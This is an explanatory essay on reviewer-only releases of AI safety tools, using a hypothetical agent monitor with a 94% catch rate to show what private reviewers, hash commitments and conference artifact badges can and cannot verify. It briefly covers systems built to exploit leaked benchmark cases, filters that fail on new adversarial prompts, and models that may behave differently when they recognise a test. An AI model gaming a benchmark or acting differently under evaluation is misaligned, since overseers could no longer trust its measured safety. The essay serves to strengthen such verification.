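# Reviewer-only code releases as a check on claims about AI safety tools

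## What a reviewer-only release is

In a reviewer-only release, the developers of a tool publish their results but share the underlying code, prompts or data only with people who are assessing those results, usually under a confidentiality agreement. Some developers of AI safety tools work this way. A safety tool is software or data for testing, monitoring or restraining an AI system, such as a filter for harmful requests or a set of test questions.

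Suppose a team builds a monitor, a program that watches an AI agent work on a computer and raises an alarm when an action looks harmful. The team publishes a paper reporting that the monitor catches 94% of harmful actions and offering the code to qualified reviewers on request. Most readers see only the reported figure and a description of the monitor, while a few people the team picks can use the code to check the claim. It is unclear how much their checks should reassure everyone else. Nobody appears to have measured how such releases of AI safety tools turn out, so much of the evidence has to come from neighboring fields such as computer security.

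### What there is to check

The monitor includes a program, the AI model that reads each action, the prompt that specifies what the model should look for, and the score above which the alarm goes off. The 94% also depends on the test actions, the labels marking which of them are harmful, the script that counts the catches, and the logs of the run. Computing researchers call any such digital object an artifact. *Artifact Review and Badging*, a training page for reviewers from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, defines the term to include both objects made for the study and objects generated by the experiment.

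*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example, the claim that a model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a test called HarmBench. According to the paper, a reader needs the prompts, the judging procedure, the scoring rubric and the exact version of the model to evaluate that claim, but developers typically withhold the prompts and leave out the instructions to raters.

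A real system can be much larger than this monitor, and partly unbuilt. The guardrail design in *SAGE* (2026) includes login checks, several detectors, output checks and a procedure for rolling back a bad release. The accompanying code implements the benchmark, the blinded judging and the statistics, but access control and rollback exist only as specified interfaces. *SAGE* discloses this, but if a paper did not, a reviewer would have to read the code to find out.

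Teams commonly keep such files in a repository. *About repositories*, a page from the code-hosting site GitHub, defines this as a place for code, files and each file's revision history. Anyone on the internet can read a public repository on GitHub, but only the owner, people the owner has invited and certain members of the owner's organization can read a private one. An invited reviewer can clone the repository, which means downloading a full copy with every past version of every file. The history helps with checking because it may show, for example, that the team moved the alarm threshold after seeing the test results. The copy stays on the reviewer's machine even if the team later withdraws the invitation.

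### Who can open it

| Type of access | Who gets the artifact | Who can check the 94% |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Anyone, without asking | Anyone, including rivals who hope to prove it wrong |
| Gated release | Anyone who applies and whom the gatekeeper approves | Approved applicants, within the terms of access |
| Reviewer-only release | People assessing the claim | Those reviewers; other readers depend on their report |
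| No access | Nobody outside the team | Nobody can rerun it; outsiders can judge the written account or build their own version |

Gated releases vary in how much they restrict access. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* describes the procedure on one large hosting site for AI models and data. By default, applicants share a username and email address and get the files at once. The main difference from public release is then that the authors have a list of names. Authors can also choose to approve each person by hand. Rejected applicants cannot apply again, and the authors can cut off an approved user at any time without notice, so a critic keeps access only as long as the authors allow it.

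A reviewer-only release limits both who can see the code and what they can use it for. *Source Code Access & Review Process*, from an accounting-software project unrelated to AI, describes a typical procedure. The reviewer emails the project their organization, the scope of the review and a deadline, then accepts a one-page confidentiality agreement. The project sends a read-only copy of the code with a checksum, a short string used to confirm that the file arrived intact. The copy expires after 30 days unless the reviewer asks for longer. This is the project's own description of its process, so it is useful for understanding the mechanics but is not evidence that reviewers find much.

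A single tool can appear in several places in the table, because its parts may be released to different people at different times. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) covers 1,554 prompts for testing whether AI models will write harmful code. Its code repository stays private during peer review and becomes public with the final version of the paper. The prompts go into a gated dataset for "bona fide researchers" doing defensive work.

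*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) draws finer distinctions, with six levels of access to whole AI systems. Some of these levels let outsiders use a system without downloading it. A reviewer with such access to the monitor could feed it new actions and count the alarms, but could not read its prompt. For test sets, *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) includes a category with public questions and private answers.

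### Inspection, reproduction and replication

Inspection means reading an artifact without running it. A reviewer who reads the monitor's prompt might find that it quotes several of the test actions as examples of what to flag, which would make the 94% much less impressive.

Reproduction means obtaining the reported result again from the team's own artifacts. The reviewer runs the team's monitor on the team's test actions, applies the team's scoring script, and checks whether the score is again 94%. A bad claim can still pass this check. For example, if the labels are wrong, the second run uses the same wrong labels and gives the same score.

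Replication tests the same claim with independently made code or data. A second group might write its own harmful actions and find that the monitor catches only 70% of them.

The boundary between the last two varies by source. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) ties replication to new data, whereas ACM requires artifacts that the second group develops completely independently. Running the original monitor on fresh test actions fits the National Academies' definition better than ACM's. ACM also swapped its two terms in 2020 to match usage in other sciences, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), so a "replicated" badge on a computing paper from before the change means what "reproduced" means now.

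Without the artifacts, a second group can't reproduce the result, but it can in principle replicate it by building a monitor from a good enough description. Suppose it does, and gets 70%. The original number may be wrong, the description may have left something out, or the two sets of harmful actions may differ in difficulty. The National Academies say that a failed replication calls for further investigation before anyone can say what it means. With the original code, the second group could at least find where the two monitors differ.

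Some releases allow even less checking. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), a study of AI systems working on reported software problems, comes with reduced public data and hash commitments for two private results files. The hashes are short fingerprints that would later show whether the files had been changed. Readers can recompute the study's numbers from its labels but, as the paper acknowledges, they cannot check the labels or rerun the experiment.

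### Why teams withhold, and what confidential review can do about it

A collection of working attacks is useful to attackers, but teams disagree about whether to restrict access to one. The prompt bank restricts access to its text. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of malicious add-on instructions for AI agents, publishes the exact text of 7,500 malicious examples and cleans up only five others, because those contain passwords or similar credentials.

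Where misuse is a real danger, confidential review is a fairly good answer, since so few people need the files. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a 2023 literature review addressed to AI companies, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people leaks it is then 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or about 2.5% for five reviewers, 39% for a hundred people and 92% for five hundred. (Wasil and colleagues print 60% for the hundred, which is roughly the chance that nobody leaks.) The 0.5% is illustrative, not measured, but the steep rise in risk is a reason to prefer a few reviewers to a long list of approved applicants.

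Test questions pose a different problem, because a model that has seen them in training can score well from memory. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a medical safety benchmark whose developers released 30% of the cases and kept 70% private. They then built two systems to exploit the public cases. One received those cases and their recommended answers in its prompt, and the other was trained on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly lower on the private ones. Because the systems were designed to exploit the released cases, the results show how contamination could affect a score but not how often it happens.

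A human reviewer can read secret questions without putting them into anybody's training data. *EA-Graph* (2026), a testbed for coding agents, releases its hidden answers on justified request and plants a different marker string in each copy, so that a leak can be traced to the person who received that copy. Questions are harder to keep confidential when they are run on a model. If the model belongs to another company, the evaluator normally has to send that company the questions in plain text, and *Double Blind Evals* (2026) notes that even with a no-logging contract, the evaluator has to trust the company to keep them out of training. The paper proposes sending both the model and the questions into encrypted hardware. A 2024 pilot of the underlying design, with the UK's AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic, was far from a working audit, since it used the old model GPT-2 and five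 rows of data.

Some also argue that secrecy is the wrong way to keep test items out of training data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) says that publishing the items helps developers recognize benchmark material and filter it out, though this works only for developers who want to filter. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the exam is sealed until it has been given and then opened to everyone. It argues that outsiders cannot audit or reuse results from tests that stay private permanently.

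A team may have no right to show a reviewer personal data or licensed material. The public files of *LoopSkill* (2026), a study of coding agents, leave out personal reports, private conversations and anything that could re-identify people. Showing these to one reviewer is a smaller disclosure than posting them, but whether it is acceptable still depends on the law and on what the people concerned agreed to. Vishwarupe and colleagues point to medical ethics boards, which review identifiable patient data without publishing it. *SAGE* restricts its licensed prompts and the responses to them, and a confidentiality agreement between a team and its reviewer cannot permit more than the license holder allowed. A reviewer can sometimes rebuild restricted material instead. Anyone with the original source can do this for one 388-prompt part of the prompt bank, using the published labels.

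Confidential review is best suited to code withheld for commercial secrecy, provided the reviewer does not work for a competitor. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, lets a company leave sensitive details out of its public report if it confirms that it gave them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party attests to them. Outsiders will find it hard to tell commercial secrecy from embarrassment, because a team that knows its 94% result is fragile has as much motive to keep its code private as a team with a valuable method. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) warned that interested parties could use restricted publication as a loophole to suppress findings in the name of responsibility.

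### Earlier proposals

The argument over restricted release in AI became heated in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model for fear of malicious use. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, report that some researchers welcomed the decision while others thought it futile or a bid for publicity. They trace much of the dispute to different beliefs about the risks, whether withholding works when another group may soon publish the same thing, and how dangerous later systems will be. They also divide release decisions into what to release, when, and to whom. A reviewer-only release is one choice about whom to release to. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established institutions to govern such choices, partly to prevent laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

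In 2023, Wasil and colleagues proposed "responsive release". Researchers who make a potentially dangerous finding write it up as usual, time-stamp the paper and store it in an encrypted private repository, with a short security statement explaining why they did not publish. The paper is released with the statement once another team publishes something sufficiently similar. If nobody does so within a set period, the researchers may publish anyway. The proposal is modelled on Robert Hooke, who established priority for his law of springs by first publishing it as an anagram, ceiiinosssttuv, which kept the law secret for a time.

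The purpose was to credit the discoverers and slow the spread of dangerous knowledge. Nobody outside needs to open the repository, so a time stamp shows when a team had a result but not whether it is right. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge difficulties, including that somebody must judge what counts as similar and that useful safety findings could go unread. Elsewhere in the paper they come closer to reviewer-only release, listing selected AI safety researchers and other trusted third parties among the possible recipients of restricted material. They also note that a team can reverse a decision to withhold but cannot take back a disclosure, which favors starting with the narrower audience when in doubt.

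Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes combining restrictions on release with outside checking. The proposal has four levels: public release, public release with redactions, controlled access for vetted replicators or attackers, and delayed release. A committee with at least one member from outside the study would approve each restriction, sign a public log entry and set a date or condition for reconsidering it. Outsiders could appeal to a new committee. This would address part of the Montreal institute's worry, since the team could no longer restrict release alone or without a public record. In a pilot for the same paper, Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an outside replication, audit or adversarial test of its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with so small a sample, the true share of papers citing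 such a check could be as high as 28%.

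## What a reviewer with private access can verify

How much an outside reviewer can verify about the monitor's 94% figure depends on which files its developers share, whether those files are the ones used for the paper, and whether the reviewer may run the monitor or only read its code. Other readers will never see the code, so what they can learn from the review also depends on what the reviewer is allowed to say afterwards.

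### From request to public statement

AI safety has no settled procedure for verifying claims through private access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, evaluators in late 2025 typically worked under one-off confidential contracts whose terms the public rarely saw. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a fuller procedure for the NeurIPS conference, but they don't report what reviewers have done in practice. Economics is a better source of practical experience, because certifiers there have been rerunning the analyses in papers based on confidential data since about 2020.

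The reviewer starts by asking for access to check a particular claim. "The monitor catches 94% of harmful actions" is too loose to test without the monitor's version, the set of actions and the alarm threshold. Under the NeurIPS proposal, authors attach a scope statement to each claim, giving the version they tested, whether the test ran offline or in a live product, which components were present, and what uncertainty remains. The reviewer and authors should also agree on what counts as a successful rerun before anyone sees the new result, because agreeing is easier then. If the AI model inside the monitor answers slightly differently each time, 468 catches instead of 470 shouldn't count as a failure.

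The next step is to vet reviewers for competence and independence. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude a reviewer who has written a paper with the authors in the past five years, has had a funding relationship with their organization in the past two, holds a significant stake in it, or has immediate family working there. These rules shrink a pool of qualified reviewers that, as Vishwarupe and colleagues concede, is small and overlaps with the laboratories under review. A team that runs its own release also decides who gets access, so it can turn away a hostile expert for reasons that look like ordinary vetting.

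The confidentiality agreement has to protect the files without silencing the reviewer. It can reasonably forbid disclosing the monitor's prompt, but letting the team approve the reviewer's conclusions is much worse, because readers of a favorable report could not tell whether the team would have allowed an unfavorable one. In the NeurIPS design, the conference, the institution hosting the files and each reviewer sign the agreement, so the team does not set the terms alone.

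Read access can mean a full copy of the repository or a login to someone else's computer. Vishwarupe and colleagues prefer a login to a secure system run by an outside host, such as a government AI safety institute, which logs who opens the files and forbids local copies. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioral testing, calls such arrangements "structured access". They allow more than querying a model from outside, but only under contracts and on secure computers. Using an outside host also prevents the team from reading the access log and working out what the reviewer suspects. However, a reviewer without a copy has nothing to consult if the team later disputes a finding, unless the host preserves the files.

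The package should contain more than the code. For a hypothetical test of weapons-related knowledge, Vishwarupe and colleagues list the full prompts and their sources, the judging instructions, the danger threshold and the reasons for it, a score for every prompt, and a hash identifying the model version. The individual scores are easy to overlook, but they matter because two runs of the monitor could each catch 470 actions and miss different ones, which would make the monitor less stable than the matching totals suggest.

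Before running anything, the reviewer needs to choose one exact version of the code to review. Git, the version-control software behind GitHub, identifies each saved state of a repository (a "commit") by a hash computed from its files and history. If the team commits a change to the monitor's prompt the next day, the new state has a different hash. *LoopSkill* used a system frozen at a named commit for its evaluation and gives a hash of the file from which it generated its results. The reviewer also has to record the versions of the monitor's software libraries and of any AI model it calls, because the libraries change and another company may update the model without changing its name.

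In *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility*, Pérignon describes how cascad, a French nonprofit he co-founded in 2019, reruns the analyses in research papers. The verifier checks the submitted files against a set of guidelines, rebuilds the authors' computing environment, obtains the data, and tries to run all the code. The verifier then compares every regenerated number and curve with the paper and reports each step, problem and discrepancy. Apart from getting access to restricted data, rebuilding the environment takes the most effort. Reruns often fail, mainly because of bugs and missing code, data or information. Pérignon cites success rates of 14% to 52% across studies in economics and finance.

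This kind of check is possible even when the data are confidential. Cascad works with CASD, a French center that gives researchers secure access to confidential records. According to CASD's *Reproducibility Certification*, the test is whether the code and the confidential data reproduce a paper's tables and figures. The certificate covers little else. 4TU.ResearchData's *CODECHECK*, a similar service for Dutch technical universities, explicitly excludes scientific correctness and code quality. Pérignon likewise separates rerunning the code from judging the paper's merit, which remains the job of editors and referees.

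A reviewer of a safety claim usually has to do both jobs, and the second takes longer. Vishwarupe and colleagues allow 40 to 60 hours per paper, shared among five to seven people, and want the panel to publish a statement of 200 to 500 words. In their invented sample, the panel finds a claim adequately supported but lists three caveats: the AI judge disagreed with human raters on about 8% of a sample, the test did not give the model the tools an agent would have, and nobody checked whether the model behaved differently because it recognized a test. Those caveats would help a reader far more than a badge would. But the panel signs by role, not by name, so readers would have to trust that the conference had applied its independence rules.

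At an economics journal, the verifier sends the report to an editor, who decides whether the paper passes. A team that recruits its own reviewers has no such editor, so unless the agreement provides otherwise, the team itself may decide whether to publish the report.

### What a hash commitment proves

Readers who can't see the files can still get some evidence that the team has not changed them, because changing one character of a file gives a completely different hash. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The team picks a long random value r and publishes

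c = H(file, r)

where H is the hash function. The team keeps the file and r private. Later it gives both to a reviewer, who computes H(file, r) and compares the answer with the published c. A match means that the reviewer has the file the team committed to.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) state in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that such a scheme must be hiding, so that c reveals nothing about the file, and binding, so that the team can't feasibly produce a different file that fits the same c. The random value r makes the scheme hiding. Suppose the team commits only to its alarm threshold, a number between 0.00 and 1.00 with two decimals. Without r, anybody could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches c. With a long random r, there are too many combinations to try.

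*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests that AI developers use commitments for material they don't want to publish, such as training data. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), a paper on proving ownership of AI models, recommends committing to the secret material, the detector, its threshold and any correction for running several tests before seeing the model under examination. An auditor later checks that the material matches the commitment and runs the test with the original threshold. This advice carries over well to safety tools. For the monitor, it would stop the team from lowering the threshold after seeing the reviewer's cases.

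The date on a commitment is only as reliable as whoever vouches for it. *LoopSkill*'s developers froze it on their own machines and archived it publicly later, so an outsider has to take their word for the freeze date. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), a study of how AI models generalize, offers stronger evidence. Its protocol required the expected file hashes, test-set sizes and random seeds to be in an outside archive before training could start. The study still corrected a denominator after the evaluation, and it documents the correction. An earlier deposit can't prevent such a change, but it makes an unannounced one much easier to detect.

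Computer security has a large working example. Anthropic publishes a ledger of software vulnerabilities that its AI models have found, with one hash for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. The ledger had 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026. Details appear when the disclosure period ends, and anyone can then compare them with the hash. According to the page, the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date on which the hash was computed or first listed, so an outsider who wants a firm date would need a saved copy of the page. Withdrawn entries keep their hash and date. Without this rule, a developer could commit to many things and quietly delete the ones that turned out badly.

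A matching hash does not show that the file is complete. Suppose the monitor's team tried 700 harmful actions, dropped 200 on which the monitor did poorly, and committed to the remaining 500. The reviewer finds that the hash matches and that the monitor catches 470 of the 500, or 94%. If the monitor caught only 110 of the dropped 200, the full result would be 580 of 700, or 83%. The commitment covers just the actions in the file, so only logs or other records of the original run could reveal the missing ones.

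A matching hash also doesn't show that the contents are accurate, because a file with wrong labels still produces a valid hash. *LoopSkill* describes the same limit in its own checks, which can tie a report to a particular piece of code but don't show that the code fixes the problem.

Hashes are also inconvenient when files need small changes. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that a trivial edit changes the hash even when the meaning stays the same. If the team removes one password from a log before showing it to the reviewer, the log no longer matches. The team could instead commit to each item separately. For example, it could publish 500 commitments, one for each test action and its label, and let the reviewer choose 50 at random to open. If 25 of the 500 labels were wrong, a reviewer who can recognize a wrong label would have about a 93% chance of finding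 at least one, while seeing only a tenth of the test set.

### Which access each claim needs

The 94% is really several claims, and they need different kinds of access.

| Claim about the monitor | Access the reviewer needs | What can still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The code exists | Permission to read the repository | The code may not run, or may not be the version behind the paper |
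| It matches the description | Permission to read the code, prompt, threshold and revision history | It may perform badly |
| It gives the reported 94% | Everything needed for a rerun: code, exact model version, test actions, labels and scoring script | The labels may be wrong, or the test actions unrepresentative |
| It works on new cases | Permission to run the monitor on the reviewer's own cases | Other kinds of cases may defeat it |
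| It is what runs in the deployed product | Access to the live system and its settings, or technical proof of what is running | The company may change it the next day |

A reviewer who reads the code can see whether an alarm blocks an action or only writes to a log, and whether the prompt matches the one in the paper. But code can match its description and still be of little use. *LoopSkill* is a control system meant to stop coding agents from marking work as finished without proper evidence. Inspecting its source confirms that the checks exist. In the evaluation, however, none of the 19 scored runs completed the full workflow, although seven had produced correct code. Inspection also could not show how often the checks would accept bad evidence, which the study did not measure.

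Testing on new cases, by contrast, does not require the source code, so a team could keep its code entirely private and still allow a serious test of that claim. The code matters when the result is poor and the reviewer wants to know why.

Problems arise when a team offers one kind of access in support of a claim that needs another. *Position* defines an "audit gap" as a mismatch between the access a piece of evidence assumes and the access an independent checker can get. The four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* give a sense of how wide this gap can be. At the lowest level, auditors query the system for a few weeks, see limited internal information, and largely accept the company's statements without checking them. They can find glaring failures but not intentional concealment. At the next level, they spend months, interview staff, read internal records, and reproduce a sample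 of the company's own tests. This should reveal cherry-picked results in the areas they examine, but they can miss problems elsewhere.

The claim about the deployed product is the hardest to verify, and reading a repository cannot establish it. The product may use the same code with a lower threshold, a cheaper AI model or a different prompt. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this problem "configuration drift", and it also affects privately reviewed security products. Auditors could develop a statistical signature of the model they tested and look for it in the public product. Another option is remote attestation, in which special hardware certifies the hash of the code it is running. Luck and colleagues describe a third, in which the company commits to a model, an auditor approves it, and each later answer comes with a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced it. The proof reveals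 nothing else about the model.

These techniques can establish that the company is still running the model that passed the test, but not that the test was good. Luck and colleagues show that a committed model can score over 99% on test data its developer knew in advance and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The team should therefore commit to the monitor's code and threshold before the reviewer reveals the new cases.

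### When the rerun succeeds and the claim fails

Suppose a reviewer with full access checks out the agreed commit, runs the monitor on the team's 500 harmful actions and finds that it catches 470, exactly the reported 94%. At least for this version of the files, the rerun rules out a typing error, a broken scoring script and an invented number. It doesn't narrow the confidence interval, because it uses the same 500 actions. If those actions are a random sample, the 95% interval is still about 91.6% to 95.8% (by the Wilson method, which is standard for proportions).

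The reviewer then writes 100 new harmful actions without showing them to the team, and the monitor catches 78. The interval for 78% is about 68.9% to 85.0%, well below the interval for the original result, so chance in the choice of cases is unlikely to explain the drop. The reviewer has reproduced the original result, but the claim that the monitor catches 94% of harmful actions does not hold on these new cases.

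The number of new cases matters. If the reviewer had written only 20 and the monitor had caught 17, the interval would have run from about 64% to 95%, which is consistent with both the team's claim and a much worse monitor. A reviewer with only an afternoon of access may not have time to write more cases than that.

The 78% does not necessarily mean that the team cheated or that the monitor memorized its test. Suppose 460 of the team's 500 actions were file deletions, of which the monitor caught 446, and 40 were data leaks, of which it caught 24. The reviewer wrote 50 of each, and the monitor caught 48 deletions and 30 leaks. In both tests, it caught roughly 97% of deletions and 60% of leaks. The totals differ because leaks made up half of the reviewer's test but only 8% of the team's. Which total is more informative depends on how often agents take each type of action in practice, which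 neither test set measures.

Private access helps here because the reviewer can look for the cause. The reviewer can use the labels to break the results down by type, and can also remove any examples in the prompt that were copied from the test set and rerun the monitor.

The reviewer can also measure how often the monitor raises false alarms, which the headline figure leaves out. This matters because a monitor that flags every action catches 100% of the harmful ones. The test requires harmless actions, and the reviewer has to supply them if the team's package contains only harmful ones.

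Real safety tools also show gaps between old and new cases, and these can be far larger than in this example. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available filters for harmful requests. The filter with the best overall score was right on 91.0% of prompts from published collections but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. The margin of error on the new set was about 8 points, far too small to explain the drop. Another filter lost only 6.5 points, so a large drop was not inevitable. Young suggests that the filters' training data may have included the published prompts. That is plausible, but the new prompts may also have been harder, since many disguised harmful requests as business or research tasks. Because all ten filters were public, Young could run this test without asking the developers.

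### A few reviewers or many readers

A reviewer-only release gives up many possible readers for a few who should be better at finding flaws. To see when this is a good exchange, let p be the chance that one person finds a particular flaw. If n people look independently, all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured p for reviewers of AI safety tools. The last column does not assume independence.

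| Who looks | Chance that each person finds the flaw | Chance that someone does, if independent | Chance that someone does, if the whole group is blind to 30% of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 skilled reviewers | 0.5 | 88% | 68% |
| 60 casual readers | 0.01 | 45% | 40% |
| 60 more attentive readers | 0.05 | 95% | 69% |

If people find flaws independently, three good reviewers are much more likely to catch a flaw than 60 readers who each have a 1% chance of finding it. It would take 207 such readers to match the reviewers. At 5% each, the 60 readers are more likely to catch it, and the two groups are even at about 3.4%. The case for private review therefore depends heavily on each reader's chance of finding a flaw, which is hard to estimate and probably differs between flaws. A mislabeled test action might be obvious to anyone who opens the file, while a subtle statistical mistake might need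 a specialist.

Readers are also easy to miscount. Sixty people may download a public repository without any of them reading the scoring script, so n is zero for a flaw in that script. But one of the 60 might be an expert on that kind of flaw whom the team would never have thought to invite. A public repository also stays open to new readers for years, whereas a private review usually ends when the reviewers hand in their report.

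The independence assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. Three reviewers with the same training may all know how to look for software bugs and all fail to question the labels. Suppose nobody in the group would recognize 30% of flaws. If each reviewer's overall chance of finding a flaw is still 0.5, their chance of finding one that the group can recognize is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The chance that at least one of the three finds the flaw is then 0.7 × (1 − 0.29³), or about 68%. Adding more reviewers of the same sort can never raise it above 70%.

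In the table, the attentive public readers' chance of finding a flaw has the same upper limit, but only because the table assumes they have the same blind spots. A more varied crowd might have fewer. If 10% of flaws were invisible to all 60 readers instead of 30%, their chance would be about 87%. This suggests choosing private reviewers for their differences as well as their skill. For example, one might know the software, another might know the statistics, and a third might spend their time attacking monitors. *Frontier AI Auditing* takes this idea further at its highest level of assurance, calling for several audit teams with "no shared dependencies".

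AI models can now do some of this reading, but sixty runs of one model don't amount to sixty independent readers. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* used an AI model to criticize its protocol and published all five of the model's rulings, but made clear that this was not external replication. Different AI systems also sometimes share blind spots. Young separately analyzed the prompts that at least seven of the ten filters got wrong. This evidence is about filters, not human reviewers, but it shows why counting checkers can overstate how much checking has taken place.

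If a team leaves a log out of the package, no reviewer can find a flaw that appears only in that log. Letting the three reviewers ask for more files might help, but inviting a fourth reviewer would not.

### What other readers must take on trust

A reader without access sees the paper, perhaps a hash, and whatever the reviewers published. If the only statement about the review is "independent experts verified our results", the reader can't tell whether the experts reran the monitor, tested new cases or spent an hour looking through the code. TRACE, a project on certifying research computations, describes a similar "transparency gap" for certified reruns, where readers have a certificate but don't know what happened when the service ran the code.

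Reviewers can avoid much of this by publishing the commit identifier, the commands they ran, the number of new test cases and the results by type, usually without revealing anything dangerous. They can also list the files they asked for and did not get. If their test cases are harmless enough, they can publish those too, so that other people can at least judge whether the cases were fair.

Even then, the reader has to trust that the reviewers were competent, that they did what they reported, and that the team did not prepare a special set of files for them. A hash helps with the last point only if the team published it before knowing what the reviewers would look for. The reader also has to trust that the reviewers were free to publish negative findings, which is easier if the confidentiality agreement is public. Unless someone keeps checking the product, the reader also has to trust that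 the company still runs the monitor the reviewers saw.

Missing reviews are harder to deal with. If the team invited four reviewers and two withdrew after finding problems, the paper may mention only the other two, who may not know about the withdrawals. A public register, opened before the first review, could list everyone who received access and the commit each person saw. This would let readers notice missing reports without exposing the code.

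## What conferences require, and a proposal for confidential review

Computing conferences have checked code in confidence for years. Many appoint an artifact evaluation committee, whose members examine the code and data behind accepted papers and award badges to papers that pass. Because the conference assigns the reviewers, a team cannot pick friendly ones, as it can when it runs its own reviewer-only release. The most detailed rules come from computer security, where authors often have attack code they would rather not publish. A team that submitted its monitor to one of these conferences would have to follow these rules, although they were not written specifically for AI safety tools.

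### What the badges mean

An Available badge means the files are in a permanent public archive, not that anyone has run them. ACM doesn't require the files to be complete, and the data behind a paper's figures can be enough. PoPETs, the journal of the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium, expects everything the researchers used, but warns that the badge doesn't mean a reviewer ran the code.

A Functional badge means that reviewers could install and run the software, that the instructions were adequate, and that the main components were included. For the monitor, reviewers would check that it starts, reads an action and returns a score. But they might not be running the real monitor, because PoPETs lets authors replace a proprietary model with a dummy that performs worse. ACM, where Functional is the lower level of the Artifacts Evaluated badge, exempts proprietary artifacts from its completeness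 requirement and asks for stand-ins for proprietary data. A team could therefore earn the badge without showing anyone the real detection model.

The meaning of a Reproduced badge depends on who awards it. At the security conferences, it means that the committee used the authors' files to obtain the paper's main results. ACM's current policy, version 1.1, by contrast, requires a different team to publish a peer-reviewed study that obtains the main results using at least some of the authors' artifacts, so a new paper can't earn the badge at the conference where it first appears. If the second team obtains the results without any of the authors' artifacts, the original paper gets a Replicated badge instead. ICSE's *Call for Artifacts Submissions* applies this policy to the 2027 International Conference on Software Engineering.

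Reproduced results don't have to be identical to the published ones. As a rule of thumb, PoPETs accepts a number within 5% of the published one. For a monitor that reportedly catches 94% of harmful actions, that allows anything from 89.3% to 98.7%. At the lower figure, the monitor misses 10.7% of harmful actions instead of 6%, and misses are what people worry about in a safety tool. Reviewers may also run a smaller experiment than the one in the paper. In its *Artifact Evaluation Process*, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy limits experiments to one day and asks authors with longer ones to design scaled-down versions.

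None of the security conferences' three badges requires the committee to test a tool on new cases. The monitor that caught 94% of the team's own actions but only 78% of a reviewer's could therefore earn all three. A badge also doesn't guarantee that the code will still run for the next person who tries it. Because review procedures vary so much between venues, ACM recommends linking each badge to a short explanation of the review behind it.

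### Where a permanently private repository stands

If the team shows its repository to reviewers but never publishes it, ACM's policy still allows the Artifacts Evaluated badge, which requires access only for reviewers. The team cannot get the Available badge, and ICSE tells authors that sharing through private links rules it out. The team could in principle get a Reproduced badge, but it would have to let outsiders use the repository and publish what they found.

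USENIX, an association of computing researchers and practitioners, starts from the opposite presumption at its security symposium. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* for 2026 required authors to make their artifacts available when they submitted the paper or to explain in an appendix why they couldn't. Acceptable reasons included licensing restrictions, possible harm to study participants, and the risk that attackers would use a method before defenses were in place. Reviewers judged the explanation, and if they disagreed with it, the authors had to provide the artifacts or have the paper dropped, according to USENIX's separate call for artifacts. Authors with a good reason to withhold one part were still expected to share the rest, so a team with a proprietary dataset was expected to publish its source code.

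A team with an accepted reason could then apply for the Functional and Reproduced badges, because the USENIX committee examines proprietary files and embargoed exploits in confidence. At least two members review each submission, and they may not keep any part of it. For sensitive files, USENIX recommends a restricted record on an archive such as Zenodo, where researchers can ask the authors for access. This would turn a reviewer-only release into a gated one controlled by the authors. USENIX does not accept GitHub repositories, public or private, for permanent storage of artifacts.

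Authors could easily misread these rules. The longer documents allow exceptions, but USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, a short summary, mentions none and threatens immediate rejection for anyone who does not share artifacts publicly and permanently.

The 2026 rules also had the odd side effect of giving teams a reason not to show sensitive code to reviewers. Acceptance depended on the continued public availability of any artifact provided at submission. Read literally, this meant that a team that showed reviewers sensitive code would have to publish it later. USENIX changed the wording for 2027. It now asks authors to submit artifacts if at all possible, even those that will never be public, and to note which ones will stay private. Only the reviewers assigned to the paper may open them. This is a clear improvement, although readers still can't tell from a paper's acceptance whether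 any of those reviewers ran the code.

IEEE S&P is much less accommodating. Under its 2027 rules, the committee will support a delayed release, for example while an exploit is under embargo, but will not evaluate proprietary artifacts that will never become public. The same rule applied in 2026, though that year's more detailed instructions let authors include proprietary models, data or code if meaningful parts of the package became public. The committee could refuse badges if the public part made no sense by itself. A wholly private repository would not qualify under either the rule or the more detailed instructions.

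There is a case for the IEEE S&P rule, since committee members have limited time and a badge on permanently private code mainly benefits its owner. But artifact evaluation is optional there, so the team can still publish its paper without badges. In practice, a rule that favors openness leaves the private repository unchecked.

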